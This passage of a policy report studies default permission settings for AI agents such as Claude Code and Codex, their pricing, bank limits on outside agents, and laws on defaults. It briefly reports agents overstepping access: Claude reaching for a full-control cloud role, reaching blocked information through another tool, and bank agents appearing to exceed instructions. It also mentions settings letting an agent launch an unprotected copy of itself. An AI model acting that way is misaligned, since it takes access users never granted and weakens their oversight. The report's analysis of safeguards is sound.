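The two figures measure different things. The 62% includes people who tried a looser setting once and went back, so it doesn't show how many had left the default for good. The 25% counts sessions, so heavy users count for more. If 10 of 100 users always turn off the checks and run three sessions a day, while the other 90 run one each with the checks on, then 30 of the 120 daily sessions, or 25%, start with the checks off, although only 10% of users turn them off.

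Some of those sessions may also have been safe. A developer might turn off permission checks inside a disposable virtual machine that holds no passwords or customer data, and she would lose little if the agent destroyed it. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions were like this.

Users can also loosen the strict default by saving rules for shell commands, as 49.5% of active command-line users had done. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that started a programming language such as Python. The second kind of rule is broader than it sounds, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had given the agent almost unrestricted use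 of the shell.

The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. If that pace had continued, the share would have passed 55% by August, when Anthropic changed the default.

OpenAI saw the same problem with Codex. Its default setting has fewer prompts because most actions can run freely in a sandbox, but Trębacz and colleagues write that frustrated users switched to full access or wrote overly broad rules. Even inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with protections off.

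A strict agent default lacks one of the main advantages of the pension plan, which employees could stay in without doing anything. A developer who keeps permission prompts on has to answer them all day. In the earlier worked example, answering 40 prompts at 10 seconds each took nearly seven minutes a day, while turning them off might take less than a minute once. Inertia therefore does little to stop her from turning them off, and it makes her less likely to turn them back on later. She may also get used to fast, uninterrupted work, so going back to the prompts would feel like a loss.

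A product's design can also make the default less effective as advice. The command that turns off Claude Code's checks includes the words "dangerously skip permissions", a clear warning against using it. But the permission prompts include ways to see fewer of them. Since version 2.1.247, a prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves the command and changes the setting for the session in one click.

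OpenAI's desktop app makes leaving the default slightly harder. *权限* ("Permissions"), an OpenAI guide from about September 2026, recommends that for most tasks users choose the mode in which the agent asks for approval. Automated review and full access appear in the permissions menu only after the user enables them in the app's settings, and the user still has to select a mode to use it. These extra steps might stop someone from switching in a moment of irritation, but OpenAI hasn't reported whether they do.

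How well a default protects users depends partly on how often they keep it. Suppose a strict default stops 60% of harmful actions when it is on, but users turn it off in 25% of sessions. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, it stops 45% of them overall. A milder default that stops 50% when it is on, but that users turn off in only 5% of sessions, stops 47.5% overall. The strict default would do better if users mostly turned it off where little could go wrong, and worse if they turned it off for their riskiest work.

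The options available to people who leave the default also matter. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 but didn't make it available to all Claude Code users until July, so in June many people who were tired of prompts had no automated reviewer to switch to. OpenAI's users faced a similar choice between frequent approvals and full access until April. In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, compared with three under automated review.

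By the end of April, most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed, was in automated review mode, although that mode wasn't the default. OpenAI employees may be unusually keen to try the company's new features. Still, many people who switch away from a strict default seem to want fewer interruptions, and don't necessarily object to having their agent checked.

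### Claude Code's new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, citing tests in which auto mode caught more dangerous commands than people did. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code could show them a one-time prompt offering to switch. Team administrators who had set a default for their organisation also kept it.

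Enterprise customers and developers who used Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider still had to turn on auto mode themselves, because Anthropic wanted to give administrators time to review the change. By November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on every plan and provider for people who work in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for protected US health data start in Manual mode instead, as do automated runs with nobody present to answer a prompt. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

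Anthropic then extended the default beyond programming. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. People who last chose Manual in a particular browser or app still start in Manual there. On Enterprise plans, most conversations in the apps start in Manual.

The new default has the least effect on people who had already turned off every check. They did so with a start-up command or a saved setting, both of which override Claude Code's built-in default. Those with a saved setting may see the one-time question, but developers who type the command each time can carry on as before.

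The share of sessions in auto mode therefore wouldn't show whether users were better protected. Suppose that before the change, 75 of every 100 sessions used prompts and 25 had no checks, and that afterwards 70 used auto mode. If 5 of the other 30 used prompts and 25 had no checks, automated review replaced prompts, but the number of unchecked sessions stayed the same. If 25 used prompts and 5 had no checks, the number of unchecked sessions fell from 25 to 5. Anthropic's October update didn't include this breakdown, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

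Comparing July with September would also confuse the effect of the new default with the effects of other changes. Anthropic's *Release notes* list new Claude Opus models on 24 July and 22 September, and a better model could reduce harm under any setting. Anthropic could get a better answer by comparing its plans, because Team users got the new default in August and Enterprise users got it later, while both had access to the new models. If sessions without checks fell on Team plans in August but on Enterprise plans only after those plans switched, the default would be the likely cause.

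The same comparison could test whether auto mode helps people get more done. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, users in auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes. But those users had chosen auto mode, and people who do more work with agents have more reason to choose it. A default introduced on a fixed date allows a fairer test because it also switches users who would never have opened the settings.

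Anthropic could also compare new users with earlier ones, much as Madrian and Shea compared employees hired before and after the pension change. People who joined Claude Code in September never had the old default, Manual mode. If far fewer of them used Manual mode three months after joining than similar people who joined in the spring, most of the difference would reflect the default rather than a settled preference.

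### Changes at Amazon, Apple and Microsoft

Other technology companies have tightened their defaults while letting users or administrators override them. These defaults are easier to keep than one that makes an agent constantly ask for permission, because they usually don't interrupt work.

Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to every new S3 bucket (a container for files) by default, unless the owner removes the block. It made this change after companies had accidentally exposed files in S3 for years. Most companies never want strangers to read their files, so they can keep the block without any effort. The change didn't apply to existing buckets.

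Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported in *State of Cloud Security* (2024) that 79% of the buckets it examined had a public-access block, up from 73% a year earlier. But about 1.5% were effectively public in both years. Some of those may have been public on purpose, for example to hold images for a website, and others may have dated from before the change. The data covers only Datadog's customers, and it can't separate the effect of the new default from that of growing awareness of the problem. Still, it suggests that a default for new buckets is slow to fix old ones. A new default for agents would likely also be slow to fix the access people have already given them.

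Apple changed the iPhone's default for tracking in iOS 14.5, released in April 2021. Before then, apps could read an advertising identifier, which companies used to follow people across apps, unless the user found a setting that limited this. Now an app must ask before it tracks someone across other companies' apps and websites. Apple also forbids apps from withholding features from people who refuse, so they lose very little by refusing. Early industry estimates of how many people agreed ranged from under a quarter to nearly half, depending on which apps and users each company counted.

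These figures show that many people refuse tracking when an app has to ask, but they don't measure how much tracking stopped. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. The newer versions contained about as much tracking software as the older ones. Apple's restriction made it harder to follow individuals, but some apps identified users by other means, in breach of Apple's rules. AI agents can also get around a narrow restriction. Anthropic warns that if a user sets one tool to "Always ask", Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

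In November 2020, Microsoft stopped letting employees approve most newly registered outside apps for their work accounts if it hadn't verified the publisher. From July 2025, its standard policy also required an administrator's approval before an outside app could reach an organisation's files and sites in Microsoft 365. Administrators can still make exceptions for particular apps or users.

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a measurement of either change. Counting the apps employees connected before and afterwards would miss any work files they copied into a personal account to use an app their company hadn't approved. A useful measurement would also include how long administrators took to answer requests and how many they approved without looking closely.

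An employee can't change Microsoft's default on her own, even if it slows her down. Anthropic gives owners of Team and Enterprise accounts similar control over Claude. For example, an owner can let a connector search email but not send it, and Anthropic says individual users can't override this. But the restriction applies only if the owner finds the setting and selects it.

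## Whether platforms will choose protective defaults, and what pricing does

A platform can protect more people by changing one default than by adding a setting that each customer has to find. Some people expect competition to push platforms towards protective defaults, but others doubt it because customers notice immediately when an agent is slow and may never notice that it is risky. Prices matter too, since until recently some users paid extra to have their agent's actions checked.

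### The case for leaving it to the market

A platform whose agent wipes a customer's database may lose that customer and others who read about it. Large companies can also demand controls before they buy. JPMorganChase recommends that organisations extend their data rules to vendors and partners, and be able to see how those companies use the data. Quartz (2026) notes that large organisations have historically named security and governance as obstacles to adopting agents, so a platform that removes those obstacles can sell more. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that consumers also say they want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase.

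Platforms have responded to some of this demand. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a business software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn off permission checks entirely. Auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May.

Anthropic has also published unflattering facts about its own product. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account before auto mode stopped it. The same announcement reported that OpenAI's automated reviewer did worse than auto mode on prompt injection, though Anthropic acknowledged that a new version OpenAI had released the week before could change the result. If companies keep making such comparisons, each has a reason to improve.

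There is little public evidence that customers leave after incidents, and this is the weakest part of the case. Railway and Vercel tightened their products after public losses, but neither company has shown that it did so because customers were leaving. Moving a live system to another company is a lot of work, so an unhappy customer may stay. Large buyers may also get controls that other customers never get.

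### The case against

Platforms can measure friction much faster than harm. Suppose a platform gives 10,000 users a loose default that carries a 0.5% yearly chance of serious loss, and another 10,000 a careful default that halves that chance. After a month it would expect about four losses in the first group and two in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it would know within days which group had more interruptions and finished less work. A product team that follows the data could therefore keep choosing the loose default without deciding that safety was unimportant.

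Platforms that charge by usage also earn more when agents run longer without supervision. Anthropic writes that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours on large tasks. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed its default to earn more, and the same change stopped more dangerous commands in its tests. But a platform with this incentive has less reason to choose a protection that makes agents stop more often. The platform also seldom bears the loss when an agent leaks data belonging to its customers' customers.

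Competition should therefore do most to encourage protections that also save users time, such as automated review and sandboxes. It should do less to encourage read-only tokens, access that expires, or a prompt before every email, because they make the agent less convenient. The evidence so far roughly fits this. Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced many prompts with automated checks, while most of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors that researchers examined in late 2025 requested more access than their features used.

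### Access risk as a hidden product attribute

Economists have studied a similar problem with hidden prices. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) defines a shrouded attribute as a feature that a firm hides even though revealing it would cost almost nothing. For example, printer makers advertised cheap printers, but over a printer's lifetime the ink cost ten times as much as the printer. Only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer.

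If every customer thought about hidden costs, hiding them would backfire, because customers would assume the worst. But some customers don't think about them at all, and a competitor that exposes the hidden costs can still fail to win those customers over. Gabaix and Laibson use the example of a hotel to show why.

Suppose a room costs $100 to supply. The hotel advertises it for $80 and recovers the other $20 from parking, phone calls and other extras that guests overlooked. A rival charges $100, includes the extras and warns guests about the first hotel's fees. The guests who listen still book the $80 room, but they now bring a mobile phone and take a taxi, an inconvenience equivalent to $10. Their total of $90 is still below the rival's $100, so the rival gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

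The same reasoning can apply to access. Suppose an agent with broad access saves a user $100 of time a month but exposes her to an average loss of $20 a month, which she overlooks. A rival's agent has narrower access and no such risk, but saves her only $85. She chooses the first agent. If the rival warns her, her choice depends on how easily she can protect herself:

| After the warning | Broad-access agent | Narrow-access agent | She chooses |
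|---|---|---|---|
| She can't protect herself | $80 | $85 | Narrow |
| She can isolate the agent for $10 of trouble | $90 | $85 | Broad |
| She can't protect herself, but others bear $18 of the $20 loss | $98 | $85 | Broad |

The second row, the hotel case, suggests that a careful platform would gain more by warning consumers than by warning developers, who can more easily run an agent in a disposable virtual machine. The third row has no equivalent in the hotel case. It is the incentive problem again, where a warning changes nothing because others bear most of the loss.

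Access risk also differs from a hidden fee in ways that make the market look better. The hotel keeps the money from parking, but a platform doesn't collect its users' losses. It gains only indirectly, from extra usage and from not having to build narrower access. A hotel also knows its parking fee, whereas a platform may not know how risky its agent is. And platforms don't always hide the danger. Claude Code, for example, has a command that includes the words "dangerously skip permissions".

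In the model, warnings like Anthropic's published comparison with OpenAI are unprofitable. But auto mode also removed permission prompts, so Anthropic wasn't asking anyone to accept a slower agent. A platform successfully advertising an agent that could do less would be stronger evidence against the model.

### Who pays for automated review

AI companies usually measure usage in text tokens, which are short pieces of text, unrelated to the access tokens that open accounts. Automated review uses extra text tokens because a second model has to read part of the session and the proposed action. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it warned that the feature might slightly increase token use, cost and delay.

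Users paid for those checks at first. On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging for them on Claude Code's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Customers on Enterprise plans, the API and outside cloud platforms stopped paying on 19 September, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a guide on a personal website. A few customers may still pay if their company routes Claude Code through its own gateway and the gateway drops the request for review. Claude Code then makes separate requests to the reviewing model. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code shows a notice if those requests cost the account money.

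Before the waiver, a user who turned off every check therefore paid less than one who kept automated review. Anthropic called the number of extra tokens small, but even a small charge can sway someone whose agent takes many actions.

Suppose a heavy user's agents take 400 actions a day that need review, 220 days a year, and each check costs one cent. That is 88,000 checks, or $880 a year. As in the earlier example, suppose that without checks the agents have a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $500,000 loss, of which she would bear a tenth. Suppose also that automated review prevents 80% of that harm. These figures are all illustrative.

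| Mode | She pays for checks | Her expected loss | Her total | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $250 | $250 | $2,500 |
| Automated review, charged to her | $880 | $50 | $930 | $1,380 |
| Automated review, paid for by the platform | $0 | $50 | $50 | $1,380 |

Review is worth its cost to everyone combined, but the user turns it off if she has to pay for it. She gains $200 a year from the checks, so she would pay at most 0.23 cents for each one. Each check is worth up to 2.27 cents to everyone combined, so at any price between those two figures she turns off a protection worth having. The example leaves out delays and wrongly blocked actions, which would lower the most she would pay.

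The waiver removes that problem but gives Anthropic another incentive. Anthropic now pays for most checks, so it can save money by using a cheaper reviewing model or by letting more actions skip review. Either change could be harmless, but customers would struggle to notice if it weren't, unless the company kept publishing how many dangerous actions its reviewer missed.

There is no public data on how many users avoided auto mode because of the charge. The waiver came only a week before auto mode became the default on several of the same plans, so either change could have caused any rise in auto mode's use that month.

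### Subscriptions, business plans and security reviews

Under per-token billing, a platform earns more when an agent works longer, even if it works on the wrong thing. The customer sees the waste on her bill, which gives her a reason to define the task narrowly and watch the agent. Under a flat subscription, the platform pays for extra work, while the customer pays nothing more until she reaches her plan's limit. The platform has a reason to prevent pointless work, but the customer has less reason to supervise. When she reaches the limit, she may buy a larger plan. Claude Code has a command that shows subscribers which features are using up their allowance.

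Neither kind of billing charges directly for access. An agent that can only read a mailbox and one that can also delete it may use the same number of text tokens. Per-token billing can make broad access slightly cheaper if an agent with narrow permissions uses extra tokens working around them.

Business plans charge for some control over access, but mainly for control over other people's settings. On Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can turn off auto mode for their entire organisation. A person working alone doesn't need this, because she can write a rule that blocks a tool in every Claude Code mode, including the one that skips permission checks. The lack of administrator controls matters more for a small firm whose employees each use a personal subscription, because the owner can ask everyone to adopt the same rules but largely has to trust them to do it.

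Account providers can make broad access more expensive by having developers pay for security reviews like those Google requires for its most sensitive scopes. If a review costs $5,000 (a made-up figure), that comes to $5 per user for an app with 1,000 users and half a cent per user for an app with a million. The fee could lead a small developer to settle for a narrower scope while barely affecting a large platform. Once a developer has paid a fixed fee, adding a second sensitive scope costs little or nothing more, so the fee no longer discourages it. A fee that rose with each scope would still give developers a reason to request less access.

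### What app markets show about price and permissions

Phone apps offer the best evidence on whether customers pay for narrower access. In *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, Kummer and Schulte (2018) studied about 300,000 Android apps using data from 2012 and 2014, when Android still listed permissions before installation. Apps that requested at least one privacy-sensitive permission were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be free, after the researchers accounted for characteristics such as category and rating.

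Kummer and Schulte also compared free and paid versions of the same app, because free apps might do different things from paid ones. The free version often requested more sensitive permissions, although the paid version presumably did at least as much. The app evidently didn't need the extra permissions to work, and Kummer and Schulte infer that developers used them to make money from users' data.

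Demand was slightly lower for apps that requested sensitive permissions, by up to about 6% after accounting for price and functions. The study had no direct data on downloads, so it mainly used the monthly growth in an app's ratings to measure demand. The true effect could be larger, because better apps may also request more permissions, which would hide some of customers' dislike of them.

A 6% fall in demand does little to deter a developer. One who loses 6 of every 100 users breaks even by earning 6.4% more from each of the rest, and profits from anything above that. Kummer and Schulte conclude that charging a small price for a more private app wouldn't have been viable in most of the market.

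Customers may care more about permissions when they can compare apps easily. In the experiments in *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy*, people chose between several similar apps, and a quarter said they would pay $1.50 more for the one with the fewest permissions. People may not actually pay what they say they would, but Kummer and Schulte also found some evidence in real downloads. Among 192 successful apps available on both Android and the iPhone, those with sensitive permissions ranked relatively worse on Android, where the permission list was more explicit. A store that displayed each agent's access next to its price might therefore have some effect on what access platforms request.

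Phone apps are an imperfect comparison for agents. Many phone developers wanted data for advertising, and access to contacts didn't make a flashlight app work any better. But broad access often does make an agent more useful, and many customers already pay for agents by subscription or usage. Customers who pay more could therefore end up giving agents broader access rather than narrower, if the expensive plans connect to more accounts.

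### Banks as a counterweight

Even if customers put little pressure on platforms, account providers can refuse a platform's requests. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" into its systems. Hong (2026) reports in *'You don't want rogue agents'* that JPMorgan blocks outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting in them. The bank still supports sharing data with the customer's permission through open banking providers, which connect accounts to other services.

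Dimon's stated reason was that outside agents are too risky for customers and for the bank. His concern is reasonable, particularly for agents that log in with a customer's password. A password can't limit an agent to certain tasks, so the agent can do everything the customer can do online. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

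JPMorgan also has a commercial reason to keep these agents out. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. An agent could compare rates every day and move idle money to an account that pays more. 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a Chinese news report on the banks' restrictions, gives a range of 3.3% to 5% for the better rates, compared with about 0.1% for an average US current account. If agents moved a tenth of the $1.6 trillion to accounts paying 3.3%, customers would earn about $5.3 billion more a year, and the banks would lose some of their cheapest funding.

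Bankers disagree about how likely this is. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could cause a kind of bank run. Wells Fargo's chief executive said the worry was overblown because customers can already switch online in a few minutes. He was speaking to investors, so he had a reason to be reassuring. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, for moving idle cash.

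The refusal fits both motives. A more revealing test would be whether JPMorgan would let an outside agent propose a transfer if the customer had to confirm the amount and recipient in the bank's own app. That would remove much of the danger while still making it easier for deposits to leave. If the bank refused even this, safety alone would not explain the refusal well.

Other account providers have set different limits on AI agents. The table combines the reports by Hong and 财联社 with PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests*, which covers Robinhood and Coinbase.

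| Account provider | What it lets outside agents do | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Receive data through open banking providers | Logging in or acting in accounts |
| Charles Schwab | Read balances and research through a planned MCP server | Transfers and other high-risk actions |
| Scalable Capital | Analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades the user approves | Payments and withdrawals |
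| Robinhood | Trade and make credit card purchases | Not reported |
| Coinbase | Trade, pay and carry out other tasks | Not reported |

Schwab's plan comes closest to the narrow option that many other services lack, because it would let an agent read an account without holding a password that also lets it move money. Blocking agents completely may protect customers less, because they can try to get around the block by giving an agent their password. Schwab already blocks Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September, dozens of times a week, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected personal agents inside customers' accounts.

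Strict providers also face competition from more permissive ones. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some smaller banks are allowing agents access while JPMorgan and other large banks restrict it. A customer who wants an agent to manage her money can move to a smaller bank, which weakens the large banks' influence over what platforms build. Meta is developing a protocol with Sierra, an AI customer service company, that would let a personal agent identify itself and obtain the customer's permission. Banks could then distinguish an agent from its owner and give it narrower access than the owner has.

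## What rules on defaults could achieve

Governments could require platforms to start every agent with narrow access, regardless of what customers and competitors prefer. Several laws already regulate the defaults of software and devices, although lawmakers drafted most of them before agents were common. Setting a default by law is fairly easy, but making it last is harder because a company that loses money from a default has a reason to move its customers off it.

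### What existing law requires

In the earlier example, an agent that files a user's receipts has full access to her Gmail account, including permission to send and permanently delete mail. Five existing rules show how far the law applies to cases like this.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover the receipts agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 25 | 25 May 2018 | Yes, if the platform serves people in the EU |
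| EU Cyber Resilience Act, secure default configuration | 11 December 2027 | Probably, if the agent is an installed app; mostly not if it is only a website |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 on human oversight | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products | No, unless someone uses it for a high-risk purpose |
| California's device password law | 1 January 2020 | No, it covers only devices |
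| UK device password rules | 29 April 2024 | No, they cover only devices |

The GDPR comes closest to forbidding the agent's access. Under Article 25, a company that decides how to use personal data must, by default, process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the company collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. If the purpose is filing receipts, a default that also lets the agent read letters from the user's doctor is hard to defend. But the platform describes the purpose, and if it writes "help with email", almost any message could count as necessary.

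The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to sell products with a secure default configuration and let users restore it. The Act doesn't list which permissions are secure for an email agent, so a platform could argue that full Gmail access is secure because a second model checks each deletion, and a regulator could reply that the agent never needed to delete anything. The requirement also applies to the settings a product comes with, which a user may be able to change in one click.

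Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, including the ability to override and stop it. Filing receipts isn't a high-risk use, but an employer that used the same agent to screen job applicants would bring it under the rule because that use is high-risk. The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an official summary, gives the new dates. The EU did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). That duty may matter when the agent writes to shops, but it doesn't limit what the agent can access.

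A permission prompt alone may not satisfy Article 14. Jenkins and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. Someone who sees only the agent's final result lacks that information, even if she has a stop button.

California law requires any device that people can log in to over the internet to have either a unique password or a setup step in which the user creates a new one. The UK similarly bans passwords shared across consumer devices. For AI agents, the closest equivalent to a shared factory password is probably a token that allows every action in an account, which neither law covers.

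### Official guidance and new bills

Official guidance mostly explains how existing duties apply to agents. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data, and that overly broad purposes are a risk. The National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a hijacked system could do. The Competition and Markets Authority has told businesses that consumer law makes them responsible for how their agents treat customers, just as it does for their employees. All of this advice still leaves platforms a wide choice of starting permissions.

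By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major bills on advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills mainly address the dangers of the model itself, so they would affect an agent's permissions indirectly.

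The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, could affect permissions most because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If the receipts agent forwarded a friend's medical news to a shop, the friend would be a third party and might have a claim. A user whose own mail the agent deleted probably wouldn't count as a third party. The draft's effect would also depend on who counts as the developer, since one company may build the model and another may choose the agent's permissions, as in the PocketOS deletion.

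The sponsors promise civil penalties and mandatory incident reporting in a draft that would also let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three, but say most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Other proposals overlap with it. Under the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, outsiders harmed by an AI system could sue its developer more easily, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws. Senator Mark Warner's July package also covers consumer AI agents, according to the policy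 newsletter The Framework (2026).

The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement after incidents involving agents. A revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, only that a defect caused the damage. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it covers the destruction of data that people don't use for work. A consumer whose agent deleted her family photos could therefore have a claim under this law, but a car-rental business that lost its bookings could not.

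### How banks undid the overdraft default

The best-documented failure of a required default comes from American banking. Before 2010, most US banks let customers overspend with a debit card and charged a fee each time. At banks that regulators studied in 2006, the median debit overdraft that led to a fee was about $20, and the median fee was $27. The 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid over 90% of the fees.

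Regulators then made refusal the default. From July 2010 for new accounts and August for existing ones, banks needed a customer's consent before charging these fees on cash-machine withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases, as *Checking Account Overdraft* (2014) explains. Without consent, the bank would normally decline the transaction at no charge. The regulators cited research on pension enrolment and expected most people to stay with the default. To prevent evasion, they required banks to give customers a separate notice, then obtain consent through an affirmative act, and to offer the same account terms to those who refused.

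*When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks got around the default of no overdraft coverage. They made new customers tick one of two boxes, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. Regulators allowed this, and their own model form had a box for each answer. Some banks also blocked online banking until existing customers had chosen. Banks stationed staff at cash machines, phoned people who often overdrew and kept asking those who had already said no. In one survey, almost half of the people who reported signing up did so at least partly to stop the marketing.

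Banks also presented the fees as a service that customers already had and were about to lose. One bank employee said that nearly everyone agreed when told that signing up would keep their account the same, because "People are scared of change". Many customers misunderstood the choice. Sixty per cent of those who reported signing up wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but no such fee existed. In a 2012 survey, more than half of the people who had paid one of the covered fees in the past year didn't believe they had agreed to it.

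The default held for most accounts but failed for many of the customers it was meant to protect:

| Accounts at large banks | Signed up for overdraft coverage |
|---|---|
| All accounts, end of 2010 | 15% |
| 4 to 10 overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 35% |
| More than 10 overdrafts in the first half of 2010 | 45% |
| New accounts at some of the banks, 2012 | Over 50% |

In *Making Consumer Finance Work*, Sarin (2019) considers the same rule a success. The share of accounts on which banks could charge the fees fell by 84%, banks lost 15% of their overdraft revenue, and Sarin found no evidence that they recovered it through other charges. Sarin and Willis agree on most of the facts. They differ mainly because Sarin counts the money customers saved, while Willis asks whether the rule reached the people who overdrew most.

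The 15% figure understates the effect on the fees the rule covered, because banks could still charge for overdrawn cheques and scheduled payments. Willis cites industry estimates of $20 billion for the covered fees in 2009 and $31.6 billion for all overdraft fees in 2011, after a fall of less than 15%. If the entire fall came from the covered fees, they dropped by at most about 28%. That is a real saving, but far smaller than the 84% drop in accounts. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the rule or an improving economy caused the fall in banks' account charges after 2010.

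Customers who signed up for overdraft coverage paid almost $260 a year in overdraft and related fees, compared with just over $35 for those who didn't, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Weighs In (Again) On Overdraft-Protection Policies*. The gap doesn't show how much signing up cost people, because customers who frequently overdrew had more reason to sign up and banks pushed them harder to do so.

A default for agents could fail in the same way if the few users who leave it also run the most sessions.

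### Cookie banners and device passwords

EU law also makes refusal the default for tracking cookies, the small files that let companies follow people across websites. A website needs the visitor's consent before using them, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The law leaves the design of the request largely to the website, which often earns money when people agree.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different tracking consent notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. More people accepted tracking when they had a simple yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighting a button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect. The paper estimates that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to third-party tracking if refusal were truly the default.

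Few websites used such a notice. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular UK websites that used one of the five leading consent tools, and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements it derived from EU law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while offering detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The sample was small, but the result matches the larger German one. Outcomes under the same legal default varied widely depending on a few buttons chosen by the company that wanted consent.

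Cookie banners also burden people who would be happy with either choice. Jenkins and colleagues cite the banners as a reason not to require consent for every decision an agent makes, because they led people to respond out of habit instead of making informed choices.

Manufacturers have much less reason to resist the device password rules. In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, mostly by trying about 60 common factory logins. A shared password saves the manufacturer a little work, but the company earns nothing by persuading customers to go back to one. Customers also have little reason to go back, since a unique password printed on the device is no harder to use.

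No published study appears to have isolated the effect of either password law. The effect would be hard to measure because old devices stay in use for years and attackers can switch to other weaknesses. Manufacturers also sell the same model in many countries, so California's law may have changed devices in places that researchers would use for comparison. The laws are a good example of a requirement that companies have little reason to fight, but they don't show how many attacks such a requirement prevents.

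### When a required default holds

Willis identifies four conditions under which a required default tends to fail: a company opposes it strongly enough to spend money undoing it, the company can reach customers while they decide, the choice is confusing, and customers don't have clear preferences. The last two normally help a default, because confused people leave things as they are, but they help the company when it controls how people see the choice.

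A rule on credit cards shows how much the first condition matters. Card issuers also need a customer's consent before they charge for spending over the credit limit, but the law that introduced this default included restrictions that in practice capped the fee at $35 per month. Issuers had the same access to confused customers as the banks did, but they had less to gain, and most decided that the remaining income didn't justify a campaign to persuade customers to consent.

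A required default is likely to last if the company doesn't profit much from moving people off it, or has no practical way to move them. Agent platforms can move users easily because they design the permission screen, some users see it dozens of times a day, and many find the choice confusing. So whether an agent's default would last depends heavily on how much the platform gains when users leave it.

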